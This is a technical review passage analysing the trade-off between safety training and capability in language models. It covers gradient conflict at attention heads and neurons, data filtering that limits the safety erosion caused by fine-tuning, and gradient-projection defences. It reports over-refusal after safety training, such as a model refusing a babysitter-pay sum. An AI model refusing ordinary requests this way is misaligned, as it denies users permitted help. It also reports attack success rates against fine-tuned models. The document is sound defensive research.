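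A further test on Llama is harder to reconcile with the conflict score. Capability was 56.0% when Cai and colleagues trained all but the highest-scoring quarter of heads, and 57.8% when they trained all but the lowest-scoring quarter. When they trained all the heads, it fell to 36.8%. If high-scoring heads caused most of the damage, also training the low-scoring ones should have made little difference. The total amount of change may matter more, or the run on all the heads may have differed in some other way.

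The scores also don't show that the models forgot how to do maths. When Cai and colleagues trained all of Qwen's heads, its GSM8K accuracy fell from 91.0% to 24.2%, but its MMLU score fell by less than a point. MMLU requires only a letter, while the GSM8K prompt asks for worked steps. Among their examples of failures, one model with all heads trained gave a wrong number with no working, and another refused to calculate a babysitter's pay. A third example had the correct final answer but no reasoning. Part of the GSM8K drop therefore seems to come from changes in answer format and over-refusal, which other studies also found after safety training. Cai and colleagues do not count how often each happened.

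### How well the score predicts the loss

To compare all four groups, Cai and colleagues divided the capability lost by the safety gained:

$$\text{cost} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{U_{\text{before}}-U_{\text{after}}}{S_{\text{after}}-S_{\text{before}}+\epsilon}\right).$$

Here $U$ is average capability, $S$ is average safety, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training Qwen's low-scoring heads lowered capability by 3.6 points and raised safety by 24.2, a ratio of 0.15. Its high-scoring heads had a ratio of 1.10. The researchers calculated a second ratio in the same way, with MMLU as the only capability measure, then correlated both ratios with the average score of each group. They repeated this with the heads sorted only by gradient conflict, and again with the heads sorted only by the effect of switching them off.

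| Cost | Model | Gradient conflict alone | Switching off alone | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | Llama | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Overall | Qwen | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Overall | Mistral | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| MMLU | Llama | −0.13 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| MMLU | Qwen | 0.52 | −0.10 | 1.00 |
| MMLU | Mistral | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.94 |

Each correlation rests on only four points, one for each group of heads. According to the University of Sussex's *Table of critical values for Pearson's r*, a correlation from four points must reach about 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level. The combined score's correlation with overall capability loss is at that threshold for Llama and Mistral and far below it for Qwen. Its correlation with loss on MMLU is stronger, but Cai and colleagues had calibrated the score on MMLU questions.

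The three models together provide stronger evidence than any one alone. The combined score ranked the four groups correctly by overall capability loss for Llama and Mistral, and swapped only one neighbouring pair for Qwen. A random ranking of four groups would be correct one time in 24, and three rankings this good would occur by chance less than 0.1% of the time if the models were independent. They share training data and calibration questions, so they aren't fully independent, but chance alone is still an unlikely explanation.

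Gradient conflict alone predicted MMLU losses poorly. When Cai and colleagues sorted Llama's attention heads into four groups by gradient conflict, the groups ended up with similar MMLU scores, between 53.1% and 55.5%, so conflict was almost no help in identifying which heads held the knowledge that MMLU tests. Sorting the heads by the effect of switching them off gave a wider range, from 49.5% to 56.9%.

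Gradient conflict alone was about as good as the combined score at finding the safest quarter of heads to train. Training the quarter it ranked lowest preserved an average capability of 60.5% for Llama, 73.8% for Qwen and 33.1% for Mistral, compared with 61.3%, 73.3% and 32.5% for the combined score. Ranking heads by switching them off was less reliable, and training the lowest-ranked quarter left Qwen with only 53.6%. It is also much slower, taking about a minute per head for 100 examples of each kind on one GPU, or at least 17 hours for Llama, whereas one backward pass gives the gradients for every head. A developer who only wants to choose which heads to train might therefore skip the switching-off part of the score.

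### Changing the calibration questions

The Qwen result depends heavily on which questions Cai and colleagues used to compute the score. With the original 500 MMLU questions, training any of the three higher-scoring groups lowered GSM8K accuracy to between 30% and 36%, and only training the lowest-scoring group preserved it. When they recalculated the scores with 100 MMLU questions, training the highest-scoring quarter gave Qwen 86.8% on GSM8K, better than any other group. Llama's groups stayed in the expected order. Cai and colleagues conclude that 100 examples are enough, but for Qwen the smaller sample removed nearly all of the difference in average capability between the highest and lowest groups, which scored 73.9% and 74.7%.

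With 100 GSM8K questions instead, the lowest-scoring group was no longer the best for either model.

| Group, from highest to lowest score | Llama GSM8K | Llama capability | Qwen GSM8K | Qwen capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.2 | 59.4 | 75.4 | 73.1 |
| 2 | 72.6 | 58.4 | 86.6 | 76.0 |
| 3 | 83.4 | 62.1 | 44.6 | 61.2 |
| 4 | 63.4 | 54.7 | 80.2 | 72.6 |

Cai and colleagues describe this pattern as an inverted U, with the best group in the middle. They suggest that some heads important for reasoning end up in the lowest group because other heads can take over when one is switched off, so the test underestimates their importance. That explanation may be true for Llama, but Qwen's capability rises, falls and rises again. The rank correlation between a group's score and its loss of capability is −0.4 for Llama and −0.6 for Qwen, so higher scores tended to go with smaller losses. Scores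 calibrated on maths problems did not usefully predict damage to maths.

Random variation between training runs may explain part of this. In the tests with 100 questions, all the GSM8K and MATH scores correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 500, which suggests a single run for each group. According to the paper, the main results are averages over three runs, though the Mistral scores on GSM8K fit this pattern too. The paper doesn't report the spread between runs for any of these averages.

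These experiments trained only the query matrices, which hold about 7% of Llama's parameters, so they don't show where conflict lies in the feed-forward stages, which contain most of the parameters and much of a model's factual knowledge. Cai and colleagues also note that the heads in conflict may change during training. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect a similar change in the opposite case, ordinary fine-tuning, where curvature can bend training towards directions that affect safety even if the first steps avoid them.

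### Shared neurons in reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, looked in the feed-forward stages for the source of a related tension. They trained 54 reward models of up to 1.7 billion parameters on human preferences for helpful answers, harmless answers or both. Without using gradients, they measured the activity of neurons (the single units in these stages) and selected the 10% with the highest average activation for each objective.

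About 50% of the neurons in either the helpfulness or the harmlessness set were in both. For random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer, the overlap was 30%. Tanwar and Atanasova then switched off different sets of neurons in the models trained on both objectives.

| Neurons switched off | Change on harmlessness tasks (points) | Change on helpfulness tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | −10.0 | −4.4 |
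| Harmlessness only | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Helpfulness only | 0.0 | −0.8 |

The shared neurons clearly mattered more, but neurons that are highly active on both kinds of data may simply be important for reading any text. To test for a conflict, Tanwar and Atanasova copied the activations of the shared neurons from a helpfulness-only model into the mixed model, did the same with a harmlessness-only model, and compared the effects. They scored each comparison +1 if both changes went in the same direction, −1 if they went in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect. On harmlessness tasks, the average was −0.50, compared with +0.38 for random neurons. This is good evidence that the two objectives use the same neurons in incompatible ways when a model judges whether to refuse. On helpfulness tasks, the average was −0.04, compared with +0.09 for random neurons, so there is little sign of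 a conflict there.

The tension may also be smaller in larger models. In the SmolLM2 family, the mixed model's validation accuracy was below the average of the two specialized models by 6.1 points at 135 million parameters, 4.0 points at 360 million and 1.0 point at 1.7 billion. The gap did not shrink steadily with size in the GPT-2 models, but the SmolLM2 pattern resembles what Xin and colleagues found in translation.

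The reward-model study and CAST agree only loosely on which layers are involved. Tanwar and Atanasova found most of their selected neurons in the last third of the layers, but they selected neurons by average activation, which favours layers where activations are generally large. Cai and colleagues found the highest-scoring heads mainly between layers 10 and 25. Neither study could have found what the other did, because the first covers only neurons and the second only attention heads.

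The two studies may also concern different side effects of safety training. *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) likewise found, in models with about 7 billion parameters, that safety and helpfulness share many neurons but need different activations from them. The neurons it identified for reasoning were distinct. Conflict over shared neurons could therefore explain why a model refuses harmless requests, but is less likely to explain lost maths ability.

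### From heads to individual problems

CAST averages gradients over hundreds of examples before comparing them, so it does not measure per-example conflict. A developer can use it to identify parameters to train or freeze, but not to predict which maths problems or facts the model will lose.

A per-example version would instead apply the Taylor formula to each task example $i$, adding up the inner products only over the heads in the group $B$ that the developer trains:

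$$\Delta L_i \approx -\eta \sum_{h\in B} \langle g_i(h),\, g_{\text{safe}}(h)\rangle.$$

For two problems and two heads, the inner products might be as follows.

| Problem | Head A | Head B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| q | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| Mean | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Head A looks safe to train and head B does not when we compare only their means, but training head A would hurt performance on problem p and training head B would not. Switching off heads has a similar weakness when researchers record only average accuracy, because a head whose removal breaks ten answers and fixes ten others appears to have no effect. A per-example version of this test would record the change in loss on each problem.

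The safety gradient should also come from the data the developer plans to train on. Cai and colleagues computed theirs from plain harmful requests, although three quarters of their training examples were harmless requests or harmful ones written to get around a model's defences.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) comes closer to this calculation. It describes computing each example's gradient with respect to the output weights of the last attention layer, subtracting the mean, and comparing examples from two datasets by cosine similarity. Gradients from the two datasets could point in opposing directions, but subtracting a mean taken over both datasets could itself produce that result.

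CAST's experiment would be a good basis for a per-example test. It trained four versions of each model, one for each group of heads, and tested them on 500 GSM8K problems. A researcher could predict the drop in performance on each problem for each version, then sample several answers before and after training to measure the change in success rate. This would give 2,000 comparisons per model instead of four. The comparisons would not be independent, because the problems share training runs, but they would show whether the score can distinguish between problems within a single run.

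## Task examples that wear down safety

When a task gradient conflicts with the safety gradient, training an already safe model on that task example should weaken its safety. Ordinary data can weaken safety substantially. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmless Alpaca instructions, and the success rate of attacks on it rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. He et al. (2024) used gradients to flag harmless-looking data that weakens safety, and a developer can leave flagged data out of training.

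### Choosing examples by gradient size

Bach and colleagues computed the gradient length for each of the 15,000 examples in Dolly. They then fine-tuned separate copies of two models on the 3,000 examples with the longest gradients, 3,000 random examples, or the 3,000 examples closest to the median length. The table gives the attack success rate (%) on 520 harmful requests and a robustness score. To compute that score, they moved the weights in 100 random directions and averaged how far the attack success rate was below 100%.

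| Training data | Qwen2.5-7B, attacks | Llama-3.1-8B, attacks | Qwen2.5-7B, robustness | Llama-3.1-8B, robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 3.2 | 78.5 | 67.7 |
| Longest gradients | 18.4 | 15.1 | 48.8 | 48.9 |
| Random | 12.7 | 9.8 | 57.0 | 52.8 |
| Median gradients | 5.8 | 4.9 | 65.5 | 59.3 |

Choosing examples near the median prevented about two thirds of the rise in successful attacks seen with random selection for Qwen, and about three quarters for Llama. Bach and colleagues suggest that long-gradient examples pull the model back towards its pretrained state. As evidence, they show that models trained on these examples produced outputs closer to the pretrained model's and further from the aligned model's. But that could also happen if the median examples changed the model less.

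The longer experiment trained three models on Dolly, then on maths problems (GSM8K), medical questions (MedMCQA) and reading comprehension (SQuAD v2). From each batch, the selector dropped examples whose loss was more than one standard deviation from the mean, then kept the 20% of the batch whose gradient lengths were closest to the median. The next table gives the attack success rate, averaged over the stages and three random seeds, with the average score on the last three tasks in brackets. EWC penalizes changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks, and O-LoRA keeps each task's update perpendicular to earlier ones.

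| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 36.7 (59.1) | 44.2 (46.5) | 16.6 (54.2) |
| Random selection | 31.1 (58.9) | 31.9 (46.8) | 11.8 (55.0) |
| EWC | 17.4 (59.5) | 40.2 (46.2) | 14.1 (55.0) |
| O-LoRA | 16.5 (55.7) | 23.3 (47.9) | 6.8 (58.8) |
| Median gradients | 10.2 (60.9) | 18.3 (46.4) | 6.0 (58.1) |
| Short gradients | 8.4 (60.1) | 13.3 (44.5) | 3.0 (56.3) |

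Median selection produced safer models than training on all examples and did not lower the average task score by more than 0.1 points. Choosing the examples with the shortest gradients made the models safer still, but their task scores were 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than with median selection. The selector also lengthened training by about half, from 14.4 to 21.6 minutes per pass over Dolly.

On Qwen3-4B, selection also protected earlier skills. The model trained on all the data scored 76.6% on GSM8K just after learning it and 40.4% at the end of the sequence. With median selection, the score fell only from 69.9% to 61.8%. Part of the smaller drop reflects learning less initially, but the final score was still 21.4 points higher.

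The order of the tasks mattered about as much as the choice of examples. When Bach and colleagues put the medical questions before the maths problems, the attack success rate against Llama fell from 31.9% to 7.8% with random selection and from 18.3% to 1.0% with median selection. A score computed for each example at the start cannot account for this effect of task order.

Most of the benefit may come from the loss filter rather than the gradient step. The loss filter leaves about 68% of each batch. In one test on Qwen3-4B, Bach and colleagues kept 60% of the batch instead of 20%, so filtering by gradient length removed only about another 8% of the batch. The attack success rate was 6.6%, close to the 6.0% from keeping 20% and well below the 16.6% from using all the data. A run with only the loss filter, which needs just a forward pass, would show whether developers need per-example gradients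 here.

### Why clipping is a weak comparison

Gradient clipping is a simpler way to limit long gradients. It shortens any batch gradient that exceeds a set length to that length and keeps all the examples. Bach and colleagues report attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B of 36.7% with a limit of 1.0, 31.2% with 0.5 and 32.4% with 0.1, compared with 10.2% for median selection. They describe this as a test on Dolly, but the figures match the averages for the four-task sequence. They conclude that the harm comes from particular examples rather than the size of the updates.

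Clipping can't really settle this, because the models were trained with AdamW, which rescales its steps so that halving every batch gradient leaves the steps almost the same length. Clipping also scales the whole batch gradient by one factor, so an example with a very long gradient still dominates its direction. A fairer comparison would limit the length of each example's gradient before averaging and keep all the data.

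Adam also makes it less likely that gradient length directly causes the damage in the first experiment, because its steps are not proportionally longer on a dataset of long-gradient examples. Gradient length may instead indicate a type of example, since the long-gradient group in Dolly consisted mostly of short answers with a high loss. That indicator is unreliable, because Wang and colleagues found that the shortest answers in Dolly did the least damage to Qwen3-8B, and *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the riskier examples in Dolly and Alpaca tend to have longer answers.

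### Size and direction

Bach and colleagues' selector does not use the gradient's direction, so its success is not evidence that conflict scores work. Gradient size still matters in a conflict score based on the inner product, because a large gradient that opposes safety only slightly can do more damage than a small one that opposes it directly.

If most ordinary examples had similar, slightly negative cosines, ranking them by length would give nearly the same order as ranking them by inner product. If the cosines varied in sign, removing long gradients would also remove the examples that help safety most. Bach and colleagues tried to measure direction, but they found only modest correlations and left the sign unclear, so their results don't show which case applies. A conflict score therefore needs to predict lost safety better than both gradient length and the loss alone.

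Guo and colleagues tested the effect of gradient direction by fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples chosen for low conflict. They selected the examples with two existing gradient rankings and tested three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two of which had extra safety training. With the first ranking, the attack success rate after fine-tuning was 53% to 55%, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. With the second, it was 62% to 71%, and for one version it was higher than with random examples. Avoiding conflict helped somewhat, but the models were still far from safe.

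The training method made a much larger difference. When Guo and colleagues used LoRA instead of training every parameter, the original model's attack success rate was 2.4% after 100 Alpaca examples and 44.8% after 5,000, so LoRA mostly delayed the damage.

Better evidence for direction comes from filtering a much larger dataset. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) computed compressed gradients for all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset. They used a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, and backpropagated through only its last four blocks. The computation took about an hour on eight GPUs. They then removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of known unsafe answers, and trained other models on the rest. The table shows the average success rate over three seeds, in percent, of an attack that adds an optimized string to a harmful request.

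| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Olmo-2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7 | 38.0 | 48.3 | 11.7 |
| Random 20% removed | 52.0 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 9.7 |
| 20% removed by a model judging the text | 47.3 | 39.0 | 46.3 | 8.7 |
| 20% removed by gradient similarity | 37.0 | 30.3 | 41.3 | 7.0 |

The filter also gave the lowest success rate for a second attack, which spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation. Scores on knowledge, maths and programming mostly stayed close to those of models trained on all the data. The safety gains are moderate, but they occurred in four models that were not used to compute the gradients.

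It is less clear what the filter detects. It removed about 40% of WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, two parts of Tulu 3 meant for safety training, and Reddy and colleagues show one removed example that flatly refuses a harmful request. Training on a refusal should make an unsafe answer less likely, so the similarity may partly reflect a shared topic. The filter also removed more of the short word problems and the traces with programming errors. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers might reinforce a habit of immediate compliance, but they stress that these patterns do not establish a cause. The removed examples were clearly shorter in only six of the 11 major subsets, so answer length alone is an unlikely explanation. A filter based on gradient length would still have been a useful control.

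### Choosing data without a conflict score

Several defences work without comparing gradients. DataShield uses internal activations to estimate how far each task example moves the model towards compliance. The difference between the average activations for harmful answers and those for refusals gives a direction, and developers can filter out the examples that shift the model furthest along it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also found that a fine-tuned model still separates harmful requests from harmless ones internally, which suggests that it can still recognize harm but becomes more willing to comply. *SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a ranker to favour task examples that are compatible with safety.

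Another option is to keep the task data and add a few safety examples. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, chose these by behaviour, favouring refusals of harmful requests across different kinds of harm. They mixed the chosen examples with 20,000 Alpaca instructions to train Llama-2-7B. With 150 chosen examples, the attack success rate on one test was 20.4%, compared with 27.4% for 150 random ones. With 1,000, the rates were 6.3% and 7.1%, so selection mattered mainly when safety data were scarce. Adding too many safety examples caused over-refusal.

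To choose safety examples, *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's own answer to each harmful request with a reference answer, using the model's activations to measure how much more strongly the reference expresses refusal. The requests with the largest gap go into the training data. When safety examples made up an extra 1% of the data, Llama3-8B-Instruct's average attack success rate over seven tasks was 13.7% with this method, compared with 59.2% for random safety examples.

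In a simpler test, they paired every harmful request with the same refusal. Training on requests the model had answered unsafely gave better protection than training on requests it already refused. This may be because a refusal the model is already likely to give has a small gradient and so changes the model little. A large gradient can therefore be useful in a safety example, even though Bach and colleagues found it risky in a task example.

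Developers can also choose the original safety data with later tasks in mind. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* reports harmfulness scores up to 10.33% lower when the safety data's internal representations are less similar to those of the later task data. This fits Ren and Sutherland's kernel account of how training on one input affects another. Developers need to know roughly what the later tasks will be to choose safety data this way.

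Other defences do the opposite and rewrite safety examples to resemble the task. The two approaches may be compatible. Similarity could let task training overwrite earlier safety training, but it could also help safety examples counteract task examples when both are in the same training run.

### Whether the harm runs both ways

At a single checkpoint, the first-order prediction is symmetric if both steps use the same learning rate. In the earlier two-parameter example, a safety step with a learning rate of 0.1 should raise the loss on task example a by 0.20, and a task step on a with the same learning rate should raise the safety loss by 0.20. If task training uses a learning rate of 0.01, the task step should raise the safety loss by only 0.02.

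Wang and colleagues derive a similar relation for a whole safety run. Let $\theta_0$ be the model before safety training, $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ the model afterwards, and $\theta'$ the result of one step on task example $i$ from $\theta_0$. Then

$$\langle \theta'-\theta_0,\; \theta_{\text{safe}}-\theta_0\rangle \approx \eta\,\big[L_i(\theta_0)-L_i(\theta_{\text{safe}})\big].$$

If safety training raised the loss on the example, the right side is negative, and a step on that example moves the parameters away from the safe model. The relation relies on the loss being nearly linear all the way from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_{\text{safe}}$, which is a much stronger assumption than linearity over one small step.

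It also starts from the model before safety training, whereas a developer who customizes a safe model starts from $\theta_{\text{safe}}$. At a minimum of the safety loss, the safety gradient is zero, so every task example has an inner product of zero with it. Any damage from a task step must then come from curvature, mainly through the second-order term of the Taylor expansion,

$$\tfrac12\,\eta^2\, g_i^\top H_{\text{safe}}\, g_i,$$

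where $H_{\text{safe}}$ holds the second derivatives of the safety loss. The corresponding term for a safety step uses the curvature of the task loss, so the two effects need not match.

In the same worked example, task example c has the gradient (−0.1, 3). With a learning rate of 0.1, a safety step raises c's loss by only about 0.02, but a step on c moves the second parameter by 0.3. If the safety loss has a second derivative of 40 along that parameter, it rises by 0.02 + ½ × 40 × 0.3² = 1.82, so training on c harms safety far more than safety training harms c. The curvature term grows with the square of the task gradient's length, which is one way gradient size could predict damage under plain gradient descent without any information about conflict.

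Guo and colleagues found some evidence that the curvatures differ in real models. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, a gradient-based measure of curvature in part of the last layer had risen 11.2 times for refusals. In a separate model trained on science questions, the measure had risen only 1.2 times for those questions. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* adds a theoretical result for longer runs, in which the lost safety grows with the fourth power of training time, so training twice as long does 16 times as much damage. This applies even if the first steps don't conflict with safety.

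Safety and capability scores also measure different kinds of change. A small change in probabilities can turn a refusal into a harmful answer, while solving a maths problem may take many correct steps. The Llama model's 69-point rise in attack success rate is therefore not directly comparable to its 14-point fall in MMLU score in the same run. Guo and colleagues also restored refusals with only ten safety examples, which brought the attack success rate down to zero after training on 100 Alpaca examples.

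Examples that weaken a model's safety are therefore not necessarily the ones on which safety training lowers its performance. None of these experiments compares the two groups directly, but Reddy and colleagues' results hint that they differ. Their filter removed 7.9% of NuminaMath, a set of maths problems with worked solutions, compared with 20% of the whole dataset. Yet maths was among the abilities that safety training damaged most in Huang and colleagues' reasoning models. The comparison is loose because the models differ and the filter measured similarity to unsafe answers, not conflict with refusals.

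## Removing the conflicting part of the update

If gradient conflict causes the alignment tax, removing the conflict during training should restore the lost capability without undoing the safety gains. Several methods try to do this with gradient projection. But projection also changes the size of the update and usually uses capability data, and either could help by itself.

### Projecting the safety gradient

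Sun and colleagues developed Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment (OGPSA), which changes ordinary safety training as follows.

1. Choose a small reference set for each capability to protect. They used 200 examples from UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions, for helpfulness and 200 from HaluEval, which contains correct and made-up answers, for truthfulness.
2. Compute the average gradient on a batch from each reference set.
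3. Turn these gradients into an orthonormal basis, which is a set of perpendicular directions of length 1. To do this, scale the first gradient to length 1, subtract from the second the part that lies along the first, and scale what is left. If almost nothing is left, discard it.
4. Remove from every safety gradient the part along each basis direction $u_j$, and train on the rest:

$$\tilde g_{\text{safe}} = g_{\text{safe}} - \sum_j \langle g_{\text{safe}}, u_j\rangle\, u_j.$$

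5. Compute a new basis every 30 steps in supervised fine-tuning, or every 5 steps in DPO.

Suppose a model has three parameters, the safety gradient is (2, 1, −1), and the reference gradients are (0, 0, 2) and (−1, 0, 1). Both reference gradients have negative inner products with the safety gradient. An orthonormal basis for their span is (0, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, 0), and removing those components from the safety gradient leaves (0, 1, 0). To first order, a step along this vector leaves both reference losses unchanged. With a learning rate of 0.1, it lowers the safety loss by 0.10, compared with 0.60 before projection. In a real model with billions of parameters, removing two directions should usually take away much less of the safety gradient.

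Unlike PCGrad, OGPSA projects whether or not the gradients conflict. In the earlier two-parameter example, the safety gradient (2, 0) helps task example b, whose gradient is (1, 0.5). Removing the part of the safety gradient that lies along b's gradient leaves (0.4, −0.8), which no longer helps b and lowers the safety loss by 0.08 instead of 0.40. OGPSA therefore tests whether any overlap, helpful or harmful, with the reference gradients matters. Sun and colleagues leave measuring the conflict to future work, so it is unclear how much of the overlap they removed was harmful.

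The table shows their results, in percent, for supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO on 10,000 safety examples. StrongReject measures resistance to two kinds of attack, and WildChat measures the share of toxic requests refused. "General data" means mixing in 10,000 UltraFeedback examples.

| Model and training | SimpleQA | IFEval | MMLU | StrongReject | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 3.33 | 64.33 | 73.50 | 44.83 | 16.00 |
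| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 0.53 | 51.94 | 72.14 | 95.53 | 65.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general data | 3.49 | 56.93 | 70.86 | 73.16 | 35.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, OGPSA | 3.03 | 63.96 | 70.64 | 97.14 | 63.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 1.90 | 67.28 | 71.07 | 56.59 | 15.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary | 0.28 | 43.25 | 69.00 | 99.87 | 59.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general data | 4.05 | 59.15 | 66.71 | 75.73 | 17.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OGPSA | 3.28 | 57.67 | 70.00 | 94.48 | 45.80 |

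For Qwen, OGPSA recovered nearly everything lost on SimpleQA and IFEval with little loss of safety, although MMLU fell by another 1.5 points. For Llama, it recovered 14 of the 24 points lost on IFEval, but the model refused noticeably fewer toxic requests.

The paper's summary figure, the mean percentage change on ten tests, makes the improvement look broader than it was. That mean rose by 8.8 points for Qwen and 13.2 for Llama. SimpleQA contributed 7.5 points for Qwen and 15.8 for Llama, so the other nine tests together slightly lowered Llama's figure. SimpleQA has so much influence because its scores start close to zero, so a gain of three percentage points more than doubles them.

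None of the ten tests measures refusals of harmless requests. A model gets no credit for a factual question it declines to answer, so the fall and recovery on SimpleQA may partly reflect how willing the model was to answer rather than what it knew.

### What the reference sets protected

Sun and colleagues also varied the reference data. These are their results for supervised fine-tuning alone on Qwen.

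| Reference data | SimpleQA | IFEval | StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 0.79 | 57.30 | 90.48 |
| UltraFeedback | 1.16 | 58.04 | 91.60 |
| HaluEval | 3.70 | 62.85 | 86.09 |
| Both | 3.61 | 63.03 | 87.43 |
| Both, basis never refreshed | 1.02 | 58.04 | 89.04 |
| GSM8K (maths problems) | 3.44 | 60.63 | 91.23 |

HaluEval gradients restored IFEval, which tests instruction following, better than UltraFeedback gradients did, and gradients from GSM8K's maths problems fully restored SimpleQA, which tests factual recall. Neither result would be expected if each reference gradient protected only its own skill. The lost SimpleQA score probably didn't depend on a direction specific to factual knowledge. More likely, HaluEval and GSM8K gradients share something with the safety gradient that affects many kinds of question, such as whether the model tries to answer at all.

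The run with a fixed basis used the same capability data and removed the same number of directions, but recovered almost nothing. This makes it less likely that OGPSA works merely by removing some part of the update, although an outdated basis may also remove less of the update. The result also suggests that measuring conflict only once, before training, can mislead, because the directions that mattered at the start were no longer the right ones later.

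Some of the safety results don't fit the theory. To first order, projection can only slow the fall in the safety loss, but with DPO alone, OGPSA raised Qwen's StrongReject score from 63.6% to 72.6%, while Llama's fell from 97.7% to 85.9%. An attack that optimizes text added to the request succeeded against Qwen 24% of the time after OGPSA, compared with 54% after ordinary DPO. The safety loss may predict these scores poorly. The paper reports no error bars, so the differences may also be variation between runs. Its later version limits the method's guarantee to small steps and the chosen reference losses, which is consistent with its claim that interference is only one source of the tax.

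### Projecting the task gradient

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses the reverse problem, in which a customer fine-tunes a safe model on data that include harmful examples. At each step, it computes a task gradient from the customer's data and a safety gradient from 100 trusted examples. If the two conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the task gradient. It then adds the safety gradient at full weight.

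The measured conflict grew with the share of harmful examples in the customer's data.

| Harmful share | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

This is good evidence that the cosine responds to harmful content. The harmless data showed no conflict on average, but fine-tuning on harmless instructions has badly weakened safety in other experiments. An average cosine near zero therefore does not mean that a dataset is safe to train on.

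One version of SafeGrad uses the ordinary loss on written refusals. The other uses the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_0\,\Vert\,p) = \sum_y p_0(y)\log\frac{p_0(y)}{p(y)}.$$

If "Sorry" and "Sure" are the only possible answers and the original model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 0.037 when that probability falls to 0.8 and 0.37 when it falls to 0.5. The penalty depends on the probabilities of all possible tokens, whereas the ordinary loss depends only on those of the tokens in one written refusal.

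With Gemma-3-4B, a sentiment classification task and a harmful share of 20%, Yi and colleagues found the following.

| Training | Harmful answers (%) | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's data only | 54.1 | 94.4 |
| Safety examples mixed in | 32.7 | 93.8 |
| SafeGrad, ordinary loss | 11.7 | 93.7 |
| SafeGrad, KL loss | 4.4 | 93.5 |

SafeGrad clearly works as a defence, but the table doesn't separate the effect of projection from the effect of giving safety more weight. Mixing 100 safety examples with 1,000 customer examples makes safety about one eleventh of each batch. SafeGrad adds a whole safety gradient at every step, giving safety roughly ten times the relative weight. If the safety and task gradients have equal length and a cosine of −0.05, a safety gradient at full weight lowers the safety loss 20 times as fast as the task gradient raises it, while one at a tenth of that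 weight lowers it only twice as fast. Real gradient lengths will differ, but weighting alone could plausibly explain much of the improvement. A weighted sum without projection would test this, but Yi and colleagues don't report one.

The choice of loss also mattered a lot. With only 10 safety examples and a harmful share of 10%, 31.5% of the model's answers were harmful with the ordinary loss and 4.6% with the KL loss, although SafeGrad used projection in both cases. The KL loss may also have protected capability. When the customer's task was GSM8K, accuracy averaged 66.2% with SafeGrad and 60.0% with undefended fine-tuning. Projection is unlikely to explain this difference, because it removes part of the task gradient. Perhaps the original model was already better at maths than the fine-tuned one, and the KL loss kept the model closer to its starting point.

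### PCGrad and the amount of safety learned

Cai and colleagues compared plain safety training with PCGrad in the attention-head experiments described earlier. With all of Qwen's heads trained, GSM8K accuracy fell from 91.0% to 24.2% after plain training but only to 88.2% with PCGrad. On its own, this result would strongly support the conflict account. The next table gives average capability, then average safety, in percent.

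| Training | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 / 67.2 | 76.9 / 57.3 | 35.5 / 50.1 |
| All heads, plain | 36.8 / 90.6 | 49.9 / 88.7 | 26.1 / 73.0 |
| All heads, PCGrad | 59.7 / 89.8 | 74.1 / 77.0 | 38.6 / 58.9 |
| Random quarter, plain | 57.8 / 94.4 | 70.5 / 78.6 | 30.9 / 66.1 |
| Random quarter, PCGrad | 60.2 / 89.8 | 57.7 / 74.6 | 35.8 / 65.9 |

PCGrad worked best on Llama, which regained most of its lost capability and stayed almost as safe. Qwen lost more than a third of its safety gain, and Mistral lost more than half. These two probably kept some of their capability because their safety improved less.

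Training a random quarter of the heads without projection gave Qwen slightly better safety than PCGrad on all heads and lost only 3.7 more points of capability. For Llama, it lost 1.9 points and gave better safety. So training fewer parameters, with no capability data in the update, also recovered most of what PCGrad recovered in these two models.

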